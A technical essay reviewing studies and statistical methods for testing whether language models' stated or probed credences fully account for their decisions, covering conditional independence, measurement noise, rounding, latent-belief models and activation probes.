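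Overfitting could explain this. Yamin and colleagues required each final group in a tree to contain at least ten rows, but ten rows may come from only two patients. A forest given only the credence can therefore learn chance differences between patients with credences of, say, 0.62 and 0.65. The action is roughly a three-level version of the credence, so a forest that sometimes splits on the action instead will make smoother predictions. Its error may fall even if the action adds no information about illness. Yamin and colleagues could have checked this by shuffling the actions among patients with similar credences and measuring how much the shuffled actions reduced the error.

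The reduction in error also depended on the direction of prediction. For Llama on colic, it was 0.6% for predictions of the action and 11% for predictions of illness. The CMI is the same in both directions, and the different error measures and baselines are unlikely to explain such a large gap.

The evidence for residual dependence is therefore strongest on heart disease, where adding the action reduced the forest's error for every model, and for Llama on diabetes, where it reduced the error by about 30%, with an interval lower bound of 21%. The fever and colic results for the other models are much weaker. On diabetes, the error did not change for GPT-5 with minimal reasoning, as would happen if the model gave almost every patient the same diagnosis. In that case, the test had little chance of detecting any dependence.

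### Whether choices moved with the credence

The second condition requires choices to shift in an orderly way as the credence rises, and the signed margin measures this. In 9 of the 16 pairs, the margin's 95% interval was strictly positive. Six intervals included zero but no negative values, and one, for Llama on fever, was entirely negative.

| | GPT-5, minimal | GPT-5, high | Llama 4 Scout | DeepSeek R1 |
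|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 0.104* | 0.059 | 0.042* | 0.192* |
| Colic | 0.050* | 0.059* | 0.266* | 0.097* |
| Fever | 0.053 | 0.103* | −0.011 | 0.148* |
| Diabetes | 0.000 | 0.031 | 0.000 | 0.010 |

Five bins give four steps between neighbouring bins, and the total rise cannot exceed 1, so the margin is at most 0.25 if all four steps count. DeepSeek's margin of 0.192 on heart disease is close to that limit, which means its choices moved steadily towards one end of the menu as its credence rose. This pair also had the second-largest reduction in prediction error, so a model's choices can follow its stated credence closely and still contain information that the credence omits.

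Llama's 0.266 on colic is above 0.25, so at most three steps counted. Either some neighbouring bins had identical choices, or Llama used too few distinct credences to fill five bins. Margins based on different numbers of steps are not directly comparable, so Llama's higher figure does not mean that it followed its credence more faithfully than DeepSeek did.

A margin of zero may mean very little. If a model never defers, the program can assign deferring a value of 1 and both diagnoses a value of 0, which keeps the index at zero in every bin, however erratically the model chooses between the diagnoses. The margin therefore cannot be negative if the model leaves any action unused, which may be why two of the diabetes margins are exactly zero. Requiring "yes" to have the highest value and "no" the lowest would rule out such assignments.

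The one violation, Llama on fever, is small. Whatever utilities are assumed, the index falls by at least about 0.01 between some pair of neighbouring bins. That is enough to reject exact agreement with the theory, but it would hardly affect predictions of what Llama will do.

### What recalibration could have shown

Recalibration lowered the CMI estimate in only one pair, GPT-5 with high reasoning on diabetes, from 0.046 to 0.034. Yamin and colleagues attribute the remaining dependence to "structural mismatches" between the stated credences and the internal representations the models use for decisions. They think the higher estimates in the other pairs reflect better calibration that does not remove the dependence.

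However, a strictly increasing recalibration keeps the same patients grouped together, so it could not have changed the CMI for any model. The fact that the dependence persisted therefore does not favor the mismatch explanation over other explanations. Better calibration alone also cannot explain the rise.

The estimates could change because isotonic regression merges neighbouring credences wherever the illness rate falls as the credence rises. With 200 patients, this often happens by chance. Suppose a model assigns a credence of 0.5 to 200 patients, of whom 110 are ill, and 0.6 to another 200, of whom 90 are ill. It treats 20% of the first group and 80% of the second, and within each group it treats ill and healthy patients at the same rate.

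| Stated credence | Treated | Ill among treated | Untreated | Ill among untreated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 40 | 22 (55%) | 160 | 88 (55%) |
| 0.6 | 160 | 72 (45%) | 40 | 18 (45%) |
| Merged at 0.5 | 200 | 94 (47%) | 200 | 106 (53%) |

The action and illness are independent given the stated credence, but not given the recalibrated one. Merging the two groups would have preserved this independence if their illness rates had been equal.

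The CMI in the merged row is only about 0.003 bits, however, while the estimate for GPT-5 with high reasoning on heart disease rose by 0.25. Merging may have had a larger effect through the estimator. After recalibration, many rows share the same credence, action and state, so the distance from such a row to its third-nearest neighbour is zero. If the software then counts only the row itself and any rows strictly closer than that distance, all three counts in the formula equal 1, and the row contributes ψ(3) − ψ(1) = 1.5 nats whatever the true dependence. Software that counts all the tied rows would instead push the estimate down. The estimate of 0.586 for Llama on colic after recalibration suggests an upward error, because even if it is in bits, it would mean that the action resolves more than half of the remaining uncertainty about who has colic.

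The same problem could inflate the original estimates for a model that favours round numbers. It would be fairer to study miscalibration by using a strictly increasing recalibration to check the software, since any change in the CMI would then be an error.

### Newer models

The latest models Smolin and Wilder tested, such as GPT-5.6 Terra, seem to leave less out of their credences. For highly capable models, the average absolute covariance was below 5% of the overall share of cases with θ = 1, compared with 24% for the failing model in the opening example. At 5%, learning the model's decision would change the probability of kidney disease by less than 2 percentage points on average, and the probability that a Werewolf player is a werewolf by less than 5 points.

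The menus may explain some of this, since the average includes instructions under which a model chose the same action for nearly everyone.

This result also concerns the latent belief, which a user never sees. To measure how much of it the stated probability captures, Smolin and Wilder predicted each of the other fifteen answers first from the stated probability alone and then from all the other answers. They scored each set of predictions by how often it ranked two cases correctly, with 0.5 as chance. For the best models, the stated probability alone achieved over 90% of the improvement over chance that all the other answers achieved together. If all the answers together scored 0.90, for example, the stated probability would score at least 0.86. The stated probability is therefore a good summary of the model's behaviour, but the part it misses could still contain information about the world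 state.

### Bets against stated confidence

A bet offers a more direct comparison, because the experimenter can work out which side a given credence favours. In *Knowing What You Know Is Not Enough*, Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues (2025) asked seven models how likely future events were. They then showed the models the market's probability and asked how much of $100 they would bet and on which side. They told the models to bet in line with their beliefs and gave them a utility function to maximise. The questions came from the forecasting site Metaculus and opened after the models' training data ended.

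Suppose a contract that pays $1 if the event happens costs m, and the model's credence, p, is higher than m. With linear utility, it should put the whole $100 on yes. With logarithmic utility, which penalises large losses more heavily, it should bet the fraction

(p − m)/(1 − m).

If p is below m, the model should bet on no. A practice task with a fair coin tested whether the models could do this. With heads priced at 0.25, the right bets are $100 and $33. GPT-4o and both Gemini 2.5 models got every version exactly right, while Gemma 2 9B chose the wrong side in two of the four versions.

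On the real questions, no model bet on the side favoured by its stated confidence more than 79% of the time, and the GPT models bet on the other side more often than not. Under logarithmic utility, most models' bets were further from the ideal than never betting would have been. However, the models chose sides consistently, with a correlation of about 0.9 between a model's choices under the two utility functions.

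The models saw the market price, which is evidence, only when betting. A model that moved its credence part of the way towards the price would bet less but in the same direction, because its credence would still be on the same side of the price. Pal and colleagues consider whether the elicitation methods fail to measure the confidence that the models act on, or whether the models' behaviour is fragile, with no fixed confidence behind it. The stability of the bets suggests that they had some consistent basis, which could be an unreported credence or just a habit of responding to the price in a certain way.

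Whether bets match a model's stated confidence is a different question from whether its credence screens off the outcome. A model that always bet against its stated confidence would score zero on matching but pass the screening-off test, because it would always make the same bet on questions with the same credence and price. Conversely, a model could always choose the side that matches its stated confidence, but stake $90 on events to which it assigns a higher, unreported probability and $10 on the rest. Only a test that included the size of the stake would show that the stated confidence omits information that affects the bets.

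The screening-off test on such data also requires conditioning on the price. Suppose a model gives a credence of 0.6 to each of 200 events. The market price is 0.4 for half of them and 0.8 for the other half, and these prices are accurate.

| Market price | Events | Events that happen | Bet of a model acting on 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 100 | 40 | Yes |
| 0.8 | 100 | 80 | No |

The model acts exactly on its credence, but 40% of the events it bets on happen, compared with 80% of those it bets against. It would appear to fail badly on a test that ignored the price. The test assumes that the utility of each action doesn't vary with the evidence, but here it does, because the payoffs depend on the price. Comparing only events with the same credence and the same price solves the problem. The experimenter also has to wait for the outcomes, and one of the example questions is about an AI company's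 revenue in 2027.

### Searching, deferring and abstaining

In a second experiment, Pal and colleagues gave models trivia questions and a search tool, with instructions to use it only if unsure. They measured whether models searched less often as their confidence rose, without assuming a particular threshold for being unsure. Models generally did search less, but the relationship was moderate, and it was close to zero for some combinations of model and elicitation method. In a third experiment, the researchers told models that their answers were wrong and recorded whether the models abandoned them. Again, models were only moderately more likely to keep the answers in which they were more confident.

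These experiments test whether confidence guides action, but the trivia data could also be used for a screening-off test, with the correctness of the model's original answer as the world state. If, at the same confidence, a model searched more often when its original answer was wrong than when it was right, it would have some information about its mistakes that it did not report.

Better-calibrated models did not reliably behave more consistently. The rank correlation between calibration and consistency averaged 0.17 across the three experiments. This is weak evidence that the two are unrelated, because a single correlation across only seven models has a standard error of about 0.4. Still, the result gives no reason to measure calibration instead of testing decisions.

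The challenge experiment also supports eliciting credences and actions in separate conversations. When the prompt asked models to end their first answer with a confidence percentage, their later behaviour became more consistent with their confidence as measured by repeated sampling. The consistency score, which runs from −1 to 1, rose by 0.19. It rose by only 0.01 when confidence was measured from token probabilities.

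*Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) examines models that can abstain instead of risking a penalty for a wrong answer. The models' stated confidence was informative, but they kept answering even when the penalties were high. Abstaining according to a simple rule based on that confidence would have avoided large losses. A model that answers every question passes the screening-off test automatically, because its action never varies. Only the second condition can detect that it doesn't use its confidence.

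### Incoherent probabilities

Yamin and colleagues tested coherence by comparing a model's probability for a patient with the weighted average of its probabilities given that a further fact is true or false. For example, a model might give a patient a probability of 0.40, or 0.60 if he is obese and 0.30 if he isn't, and put his chance of being obese at 50%. The weighted average is 0.45, so the gap is 12.5% of the original 0.40. Estimation error would be expected to produce some gap, so they also trained random forests on the true risks, with and without the further fact, and measured the gap between the forests' predictions. The language models' gaps were typically much larger, and no model was consistently the best.

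In *Dutch Books for Language Models*, Andrews and Sarkar (2026) measured incoherence by the profit available from a Dutch book, a set of bets that makes money whatever happens. They showed 15 models a stock's returns over the previous 60 trading days. They then divided the possible returns for the next day into four ranges and asked for the probability of each of the 14 events that can be formed from them, using a separate session for each event. A linear program found the bets with the largest guaranteed profit at each model's stated probabilities.

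In one case, a model gave a probability of 0.400 to a return between −1 and 0 standard deviations, 0.383 to one between 0 and 1, and 0.817 to one between −1 and 1. A trader can buy a $1 bet on each of the two narrow ranges for a total of $0.783 and sell a $1 bet on the wide range for $0.817. The payouts cancel whatever the stock does, leaving a profit of $0.033, or about $0.011 per dollar staked across the three bets.

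The average guaranteed profit per unit staked ranged from 0.002 for GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight OpenAI model, to 0.199 for Mistral Small 3.2. The models differed much less in accuracy, although the more coherent ones also tended to be more accurate. Asking GPT-OSS-120B about all 14 events in one prompt reduced its incoherence almost to the level expected from rounding.

None of these models had to make a decision. The profit is calculated as if a model would trade at its stated probabilities, which the Metaculus bets give reason to doubt. Andrews and Sarkar note that coherence is a property of the responses, which may not correspond to "true" beliefs. A model could state each event's historical frequency, which would be perfectly coherent, and then pick stocks based on a news headline. Such a model would leave the trader no profit but could still fail the screening-off test.

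Incoherence does give that test two candidate credences for the same event. In the example above, the model gave the wide range a probability of 0.817 when asked directly, but its answers about the two narrow ranges add up to 0.783. An experimenter could also ask it to choose an action whose payoff depends on whether the return falls in the wide range, repeat this for many stocks, and condition first on the direct answer and then on the sum. If only the sum screened off the action from the outcome, the answers about the narrow ranges would better indicate what the model acts on.

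## Error in the measured credence

The test treats each stated credence as an exact measurement of the model's belief. But a model often gives a different number when someone repeats the question, so any single number measures the belief with some error. This error can make a model fail the test even if its belief fully accounts for its decisions.

Suppose a model states a credence of 0.4 for each of 1,000 patients. Its latent belief is 0.3 for half of them and 0.5 for the other half, and both beliefs are correct. By chance, the stated credence is too high for the first half and too low for the second. The model treats 30% of the first half and 70% of the second.

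| Latent belief | Patients | Treated | Ill among treated | Ill among untreated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 500 | 150 | 45 (30%) | 105 (30%) |
| 0.5 | 500 | 350 | 175 (50%) | 75 (50%) |
| All (stated 0.4) | 1,000 | 500 | 220 (44%) | 180 (36%) |

The illness rates match within each of the first two rows, so the action and the illness are independent given the latent belief. An experimenter who sees only the stated credence of 0.4 will find a gap of 8 percentage points in the illness rates and reject conditional independence.

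### How much dependence noise leaves behind

Choose units in which the latent belief, z, has a variance of 1 across patients. The report is p = z + e, where the noise e has variance σ² and is unrelated to the belief, the action and the illness. Suppose that the treatment rate and the illness rate both rise linearly with z, with slopes a and t, and that z screens off the action from the state. Then

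Cov(A, θ) = a · t · Var(z) = a · t,

Cov(A, θ | p) = a · t · Var(z | p).

The share of the original covariance that survives conditioning on the report is therefore Var(z | p). If z and e are normally distributed, this equals

σ²/(1 + σ²).

With a noise variance of 0.25, the share is 0.25/1.25, or 20%. Averaging five independent reports cuts the noise variance to 0.05, and the share falls to 0.05/1.05, or about 5%.

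In psychology, a measurement's *reliability* is the share of its variance that comes from the thing being measured. Here the reliability of one report is 1/1.25, or 0.8, and the surviving share is one minus the reliability. As the noise grows, the surviving share approaches 100%, because conditioning on a report that is almost all noise is nearly the same as pooling all the patients. *Causal Discovery in the Presence of Measurement Error* (2017) gives a similar linear example, in which the true partial correlation is zero but the measured one rises steadily as the conditioning variable gets noisier.

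Researchers who study people have the same problem whenever they "control for" something they have measured badly. Westfall and Yarkoni (2016), in *Statistically Controlling for Confounding Constructs Is Harder than You Think*, illustrate it with ice cream sales and deaths in swimming pools, which both rise on hot days. In simulated data for 120 days, the two had a correlation of 0.49. Controlling for the recorded temperature reduced it to −0.02, but controlling for people's ratings of how hot it felt, with a reliability of 0.4, reduced it only to 0.33. When they repeated the simulation 10,000 times, the association was still statistically significant after controlling for the ratings in 92% of runs.

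Even at a reliability of 0.8, which psychologists usually consider acceptable, measurement noise can cause false alarms, and larger samples make them more likely. The 8-point gap in the table above would cause a false alarm in 21% of experiments with 200 patients and 95% of experiments with 2,000. Adding patients makes the estimate of the gap more precise but doesn't shrink the gap, because the gap comes from the noise.

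Only noise in the credence has this effect. Random variation in the model's actions makes any dependence harder to detect but cannot create one.

### How noisy the reports are

Yamin and colleagues measured how much the stated credence varied across their five repeats of each case. The standard deviation averaged about 0.10 across the 16 model-task pairs and ranged from 0.04 for Llama on diabetes to 0.17 for GPT-5 with minimal reasoning on colic. If the latent belief had a standard deviation of 0.20 across patients, noise with a standard deviation of 0.10 would have a quarter of the belief's variance, as in the calculation above. Averaging the five reports for each case would have removed most of this noise, but they analysed each repeat as a separate row.

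The noise may be smaller than these figures suggest. Yamin and colleagues used a second prompt, which told the model that they would score its probability by squared error, and compared its answers to the two prompts for the same patients. If the answers are independent, the typical (root-mean-square) difference between them cannot be smaller than the noise in either one. But in 7 of the 16 pairs, the difference was smaller than the reported standard deviation. The standard deviation may include some variation between patients, or the paired answers may not have been independent. For GPT-5 with high reasoning, the typical difference was only 0.07. If the two prompts were independent and equally noisy, each would have had noise of at most 0.05. If the belief varies by 0.20, noise of 0.05 would leave only 6% of the dependence.

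Llama had the opposite problem. Its answers to the two prompts typically differed by 0.22, but noise of 0.10 in each would produce a difference of only about 0.14, so the change in wording must also have shifted the answers. Repeating one prompt and averaging the answers would neither reveal nor remove this error. The error would be harmless only if the new wording shifted the answers by the same amount for all patients with the same latent belief.

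Models differ widely in how repeatable their answers are. *Prompt changes that raise individual-level agreement in language model survey simulations* (2026) had three models imitate survey respondents ten times each. On two questions, the reliability of a single answer was 0.60 and 0.77 for GPT-5.4-mini, about 0.97 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 0.98 for Gemini 3 Flash. If models' credences were as repeatable as these answers, 2% to 40% of the dependence would remain because of noise.

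### Whether noise explains the heart disease results

On heart disease, adding the model's action to its stated credence improved predictions of illness for every model. We can calculate how much of this improvement could have come from noise in the stated credence.

Assume that the latent belief is calibrated and screens off the action. The action then helps only by giving information about the latent belief, so it cannot help more than knowing the belief exactly. If the noise has a standard deviation of s, replacing the report with the exact belief lowers the mean squared error by at most s². Because the cases covered the range of true risks evenly, the error that remains is at least 1/6. For ideal predictors, the proportional reduction is therefore at most

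s²/(1/6 + s²).

| | Reported standard deviation | Largest reduction from noise | Observed reduction (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, minimal | 0.079 | 3.6% | 18.4% (1.0 to 31.7) |
| GPT-5, high | 0.059 | 2.1% | 9.9% (2.9 to 17.8) |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.159 | 13.2% | 14.6% (6.2 to 22.6) |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.078 | 3.5% | 22.4% (9.6 to 33.0) |

Noise could account for nearly all of Llama's result. It is too small to explain DeepSeek's result, and probably too small to explain GPT-5's with high reasoning, although the lower end of that interval is close to the most that noise could explain. The interval for GPT-5 with minimal reasoning is too wide to tell whether noise could explain the result. If the reported standard deviations overstate the noise, then noise could explain even less of each result.

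However, the calculation depends on how well the model's beliefs are calibrated. If they ran only from 0.25 to 0.75 while the true risks ran from 0 to 1, a small error in the report would correspond to an error in the risk twice as large, and the limits would be up to four times as high. Overfitting by the random forests could also have increased the observed reductions.

### Rounding

A model can also misstate its belief by favouring round numbers, even when its output isn't random. *Beyond 0–100* (Dai and Wang, 2026) asked six models to rate their confidence in their own answers to exam, mathematics and general-knowledge questions. Dai and Wang set the temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks its next word, to zero. The models could give any whole number from 0 to 100, but each gave only 15 to 28 different numbers. The three most common numbers made up 78% to 92% of each model's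 ratings. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave 100 for 68% of the questions, although only 79% of those answers were correct.

Credences about patients may be less concentrated than a model's credences in its own answers, because models are often confident in their answers and may be less sure of a diagnosis. But any rounding merges cases about which the model's beliefs differ. Suppose a model's beliefs are spread evenly over a range of width w, it states the same number for all of them, and it treats everyone above the middle of the range. The average belief is then w/2 higher for treated patients than for untreated ones. If the model rounds to the nearest 0.1, the gap is 5 percentage points. If it states 0.8 for everything from 0.6 to 1, the gap is 20 points.

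Asking again doesn't reduce rounding error if the model rounds the same way every time, but changing the scale may. Dai and Wang found that every model's ratings separated its right answers from its wrong ones more efficiently on a scale from 0 to 20 than on one from 0 to 100.

Statistical corrections for rounding also exist. *A Conditional Independence Test in the Presence of Discretization* (2024) infers how continuous variables are related from rounded versions alone, and *A Sample Efficient Conditional Independence Test in the Presence of Discretization* (2025) proposes a successor. Here, only the credence would need such a correction, because the actions and diagnoses really are categories.

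### Unreliable reports and unreported knowledge

A failure caused by noise still matters to someone who reads a single report. In the first table of this section, among patients with a report of 0.4, those who were treated are more likely to be ill than those who weren't. A doctor who sees 0.4 beside a decision to treat is therefore missing some of the information that affected the decision.

The model in that table reports what it believes, though unreliably, and averaging its answers to repeated questions would separate the two groups of patients. We could conclude that a model has knowledge it *never* reports only if its decisions distinguished between patients and its reports did not, no matter how often we asked. This would be true of the failing model in the opening example if it stated 0.4 every time.

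An experimenter with one report per patient cannot tell these two situations apart. Sajadi (2026), in *Marginal Independence and Sensitivity-Adjusted Residual-Covariance Testing under Additive Measurement Error*, splits the covariance that remains after conditioning on a noisy measure into two parts. In the notation used here,

E[Cov(A, θ | p)] = E[Cov(A, θ | z)] + E[Cov(E[A | z], E[θ | z] | p)].

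The first part on the right is real dependence, which would remain even if we knew the latent belief. The second is leakage, which arises because patients with the same report have different beliefs.

Sajadi gives an example in which different mixtures of the two parts produce identical data. For simplicity, the report, the action and the state are continuous variables, each with a variance of 1. The report correlates at 0.3 with both the action and the state, which correlate at 0.18 with each other. Controlling for the report leaves a covariance of 0.18 − 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09 between the action and the state. The interpretation of this covariance depends on how noisy the report is.

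| Share of the report's variance due to noise | Leakage | Real dependence |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.09 | 0 |
| 25% | 0.03 | 0.06 |

A second report on each patient resolves the ambiguity. If the noise in the two reports is independent, their covariance is the variance of the latent belief, which is 0.5 in the first row and 0.75 in the second. When the relationships are linear, the real dependence is proportional to

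Cov(A, θ) − Cov(A, p₁) · Cov(θ, p₂)/Cov(p₁, p₂),

and is zero exactly when this expression is zero. In the first row it gives 0.18 − 0.09/0.5 = 0, and in the second 0.18 − 0.09/0.75 = 0.06.

Sajadi recommends a more cautious test, which requires only a lower limit on the ratio of true variance to noise. The experimenter can obtain this limit by repeating the measurement for a small random sample, such as 50 cases. The experimenter then calculates the most leakage that the limit allows and reports a failure only if the remaining covariance is clearly larger. The test can miss real dependence smaller than the possible leakage, but noise alone should rarely cause a false alarm.

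Repeating a prompt reveals only errors that vary between answers. If a model always reports credences of 0.3 and 0.5 as 0.4, both methods will count the resulting dependence as real. This is reasonable for the second question, since the model never reports the difference when given that prompt, though it might when given another.

### A belief inferred from sixteen answers

Westfall and Yarkoni recommend collecting several measures of the same thing and modelling the error in each. They applied this approach to data from 604 people who had taken two personality questionnaires. In ordinary regressions, each questionnaire's measure of extraversion appeared to improve predictions of many kinds of behaviour beyond what the other provided. When they allowed for measurement error, almost all of these separate contributions disappeared.

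Smolin and Wilder take a similar approach with language models. They used 500 cases in each of three domains: patients from a US health survey who might have chronic kidney disease, Werewolf games played by language models, and experiments in social science. They tested nine models, from the small Gemma 3 4B to GPT-5.6 Terra. For each case, a model answered sixteen prompts:

- one asking for a numerical probability
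- one asking how likely the event was, on a five-point scale from "very unlikely" to "very likely"
- one asking which of five ranges contained the probability
- thirteen asking for a decision, of which one was open and the others set a threshold, costs or the terms of a bet.

They assume that each case has one latent belief, z, and that once z is fixed, the sixteen answers are independent of one another. Anything else that makes the answers agree must therefore act through z. For decision j, the log-odds of acting are a linear function of the log-odds of the belief:

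ln[Pr(aⱼ = 1 | z)/Pr(aⱼ = 0 | z)] = αⱼ + βⱼ ln[z/(1 − z)], with βⱼ > 0.

Requiring βⱼ to be positive means the model acts more often as z rises. It is equally likely to act or not when the log-odds of z equal −αⱼ/βⱼ. For example, if βⱼ is 2 and αⱼ is 4.39, this happens at a belief of 0.1. The model acts 18% of the time at a belief of 0.05 and 84% of the time at 0.2. A larger βⱼ would make the switch sharper.

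The stated probability follows a beta distribution, a standard distribution for numbers between 0 and 1:

p | z ~ Beta(φz, φ(1 − z)).

Reports of a belief z have mean z and variance z(1 − z)/(φ + 1), so a higher φ means more precise reports. If φ is 23, reports of a belief of 0.4 have a standard deviation of 0.10. The two five-category answers follow an ordered version of the decision rule.

Setting the mean report equal to z is a convention that fixes the scale of the latent belief. If a model consistently understated its confidence, z would be too low as well. The method can average out random errors in the reports, but it can't show that the average report is the probability the model acts on.

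### Predicting answers the experimenter has hidden

If a model's answers reflect one belief, we should be able to predict some of them from the others. Smolin and Wilder tested this in three steps.

1. They estimated α, β, φ and the distribution of z from about 80% of the cases, including some used only to decide when to stop fitting.
2. For each remaining case, they hid either the thirteen decisions or the three answers about probability, and inferred z from the rest.
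3. They predicted the hidden answers from z.

The measure of success was concordance, the share of pairs of cases ranked correctly. For highly capable models, concordance was between about 0.8 and 0.95, and the predictions explained 60% to 90% of the variance in the hidden answers. Less capable models did much worse.

Giving each case two latent numbers instead of one did not detectably improve predictions. This is evidence against one kind of unreported knowledge. If a model used a sign on the electrocardiogram in all its decisions but not in its answers about probability, its decisions would agree with each other more closely than with its reports, and a second number could capture the difference. But this comparison would not detect information that affected only one decision, because that information would not help predict the others.

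A harder test was to predict answers to a type of question absent from the fitted data. The twelve decisions with stated conditions used three equivalent framings, and each implied a threshold, τⱼ, for a model that cares only about expected payoffs. Smolin and Wilder replaced the separate α and β for each decision with one pair for all of them:

ln[Pr(aⱼ = 1 | z)/Pr(aⱼ = 0 | z)] = α + β(ln[z/(1 − z)] − ln[τⱼ/(1 − τⱼ)]).

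They could then fit the equation to decisions with thresholds and costs, for instance, and use it to predict bets. They could also fit it to decisions in two domains and predict those in the third, or combine the two tests. For the most capable models, the predictions still ranked cases almost perfectly and explained about 60% to 80% of the variance. The predictions were much less accurate for less capable models.

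This transfer is better evidence of a belief than success on familiar questions. A general impression of how serious a case sounds could make all of a model's answers rise and fall together, but it would not by itself lead the model to accept a bet at one set of odds and decline it at another. Using several wordings also averages out errors specific to one prompt, such as the one that moved Llama's answers.

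For the best models, a single stated probability predicts the other answers nearly as well as the full set does, but for the weakest models it predicts them much less well.

### Including the decision in the estimate

Accurate predictions of a model's choices don't show that its belief screens off the world state, meaning that the choices are independent of the state given the belief. Smolin and Wilder tested this separately and found little remaining dependence in highly capable models, but they inferred the belief partly from the decision being tested, which can hide real dependence.

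Suppose the other fifteen answers give an estimate of q for the probability a model assigns to a patient being ill. The model decides whether to screen partly on the basis of a sign that those answers don't reflect. As a result, illness is 10 percentage points more common than q among the patients it screens and 10 points less common than q among the rest, so the real gap between the two groups is 20 points.

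Suppose the decision also affects the estimate, so that a "yes" raises it by 0.03 and a "no" lowers it by 0.03. At an estimate of 0.43, the screened patients have q = 0.40, and 50% of them are ill. The unscreened patients have q = 0.46, and 36% of them are ill. The gap has shrunk to 14 points because the experimenter is comparing screened patients with unscreened ones whose other answers suggested a higher risk. If the decision moved the estimate by 0.10 in each direction, the gap would disappear.

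Leaving the tested decision out of the estimate would prevent this. Smolin and Wilder already inferred beliefs this way to see how well the other fifteen answers predicted each one, so the check would require no new queries.

However, leaving the decision out lets some leakage remain, because fifteen answers still measure the belief with some error. Including the decision removes this leakage if the latent belief is calibrated and the equations are right, because the estimate is then the best prediction of illness that the sixteen answers allow, and the decision cannot improve it. If everything were linear, the version with the decision would understate any real dependence and the version without it would overstate it, provided the model favours sicker patients. An experimenter could calculate both to get a range.

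In the linear case, including the decision would understate the real dependence by only a sixteenth if all sixteen answers were equally informative. The understatement would be larger if the decision carried more weight than the other answers, as it might if the model switches sharply near the patient's risk.

A second limitation would remain even if the tested decision were left out when inferring the belief. Twelve of the other fifteen answers are also decisions, so if the model uses the unreported sign in all of them, the inferred belief will reflect that sign. The model would then correctly pass the test, because a single belief accounts for its decisions, but it would not have reported that belief. To find out whether the model reports what it knows, an experimenter should infer the belief from only the three answers about probability and allow for the noise in them.

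### Differences between runs

So far, we have assumed that the noise is random error in reporting a fixed belief. But if a model reasons its way to different conclusions in different runs, its reports vary because its beliefs vary.

Smolin and Wilder had Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2 reason about a case before stating a probability, to separate variation in the reasoning from variation in the probability stated after it. For each of 30 cases per domain, they sampled five passages of reasoning without asking for a number, then sampled five probabilities after each passage, which gave 750 probabilities for each model and domain. About half the variance in the probabilities for a given case came from differences between the passages, and the rest arose after the reasoning was complete.

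In a larger version of the experiment, Smolin and Wilder used 20 passages per case and asked all 16 questions after each. They predicted decisions from reports and reports from decisions, using answers that followed either the same passage or a different one about the same case. Answers that followed a different passage were still useful, which suggests that runs of the same model tend to have similar beliefs. Answers that followed the same passage usually gave better predictions, sometimes much better.

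A report from one run may therefore misdescribe the belief behind an action in another, even if the model answers sincerely in both. Yamin and colleagues use separate conversations, so they always compare a report from one run with an action from another. The next table gives the share of the covariance between action and illness that would remain after conditioning, even if the action in each run depended only on the belief in that run. It assumes that the belief has a standard deviation of 0.20 across patients, that reports on one patient have a standard deviation of 0.10, and that half of the variance on each patient comes from the reasoning.

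| Credence the experimenter conditions on | Surviving share |
|---|---|
| One report from another run | 20% |
| Average of five reports, each from a different run | 5% |
| One report after the same reasoning as the action | 10% |
| Average of five reports after the same reasoning as the action | 2% |

An experimenter who can see a model's token probabilities, the chances it gives to each possible next piece of text, can remove some of the noise without asking again. In *From Model Choice to Model Belief*, Sun and Zhang (2026) proved that the probabilities a model gives to its options just before it chooses, averaged over many runs, equal the frequency with which it chooses each option, and that this average is a more precise estimate than a count of the choices. In their experiment with simulated shoppers, using it reduced the computation required by a factor of up to 20. An experimenter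 could similarly average the numbers a model might state as its credence, weighted by their probabilities. But token probabilities depend on the text the model has already written in that run, so using them doesn't remove the variation that comes from its reasoning.

Averaging reports over runs can also create a false failure. Suppose a model puts the risk of illness for 500 patients at 0.1 in half of its runs and 0.7 in the other half. For another 500, it always puts the risk at 0.4. The average report is then 0.4 for everyone. If the model treats whenever its belief exceeds 0.5, it will treat half of the first group and none of the second. If 50% of the first group and 30% of the second are ill, then 50% of the treated patients are ill, but only 37% of the untreated. The averaged credence fails to screen off illness from the decision, even though the model acted on its belief in every run.

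Asking for the credence and the action after the same reasoning avoids this problem. Every patient for whom the model reports a belief of 0.7 gets treatment and nobody else does, so no dependence remains within any level of belief. But the reasoning may already contain a conclusion such as "this patient is probably ill", and both answers may repeat it. A pass would then show only that the model's answers are consistent with what it has just written, not that they would agree if it formed its view of the patient afresh.

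## Credences read from activations

When a model states a probability, its choice of words adds rounding and random variation. A probe avoids both by computing a credence from the network's activations. But experimenters usually train probes on the same kind of outcome that the test uses, and this can make the test pass whatever the model does.

### Training a probe

When a language model processes text, each layer computes a list of numbers, called activations, for every token (a word or part of a word). Llama 3.1 8B, an open-weight model from Meta, has 32 layers, each of which computes 4,096 numbers per token. Building a probe for the heart disease task would take three steps.

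1. Give the model descriptions of patients whose diagnoses are on record, and save the activations from one layer at the last token. A token's activations can draw only on the text up to that point, so only the last token's can reflect the whole description.
2. Fit a weight for each of the 4,096 numbers, so that their weighted sum is high for ill patients and low for healthy ones.
3. Use the same weights to compute a probability for new patients.

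The usual formula is logistic. In the version that Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, use, the probed credence is

p̂ = 1/(1 + exp(−w · (h − μ))),

where h is the list of activations, μ is its average over the training cases, and w is the list of weights. The experimenter then groups patients by p̂ instead of the stated credence, and the rest of the test stays the same.

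The test must use patients the probe was not trained on. A probe with 4,096 weights, trained on a few hundred patients, could fit every diagnosis. Its outputs for those patients would be close to 1 for the ill and 0 for the healthy, so patients with similar outputs would never differ in illness, and any model would pass the test.

In *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*, Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues (2026) trained probes to predict whether a forecasting model's answers would turn out to be right. The probes were much better calibrated than the model's stated confidence. However, training on outcomes rewards calibration, and Yamin and colleagues point out that the labels bring in information from outside the model, which makes it harder to interpret a probe's output as the model's belief.

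Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, explain the difference with an analogy. A man is paid for accurate stock forecasts, and he makes all of them by reversing the predictions of his uncle, who is always wrong. The man's forecasts contain the uncle's information, but they are not the uncle's opinions, and the uncle doesn't use them when he buys stocks.

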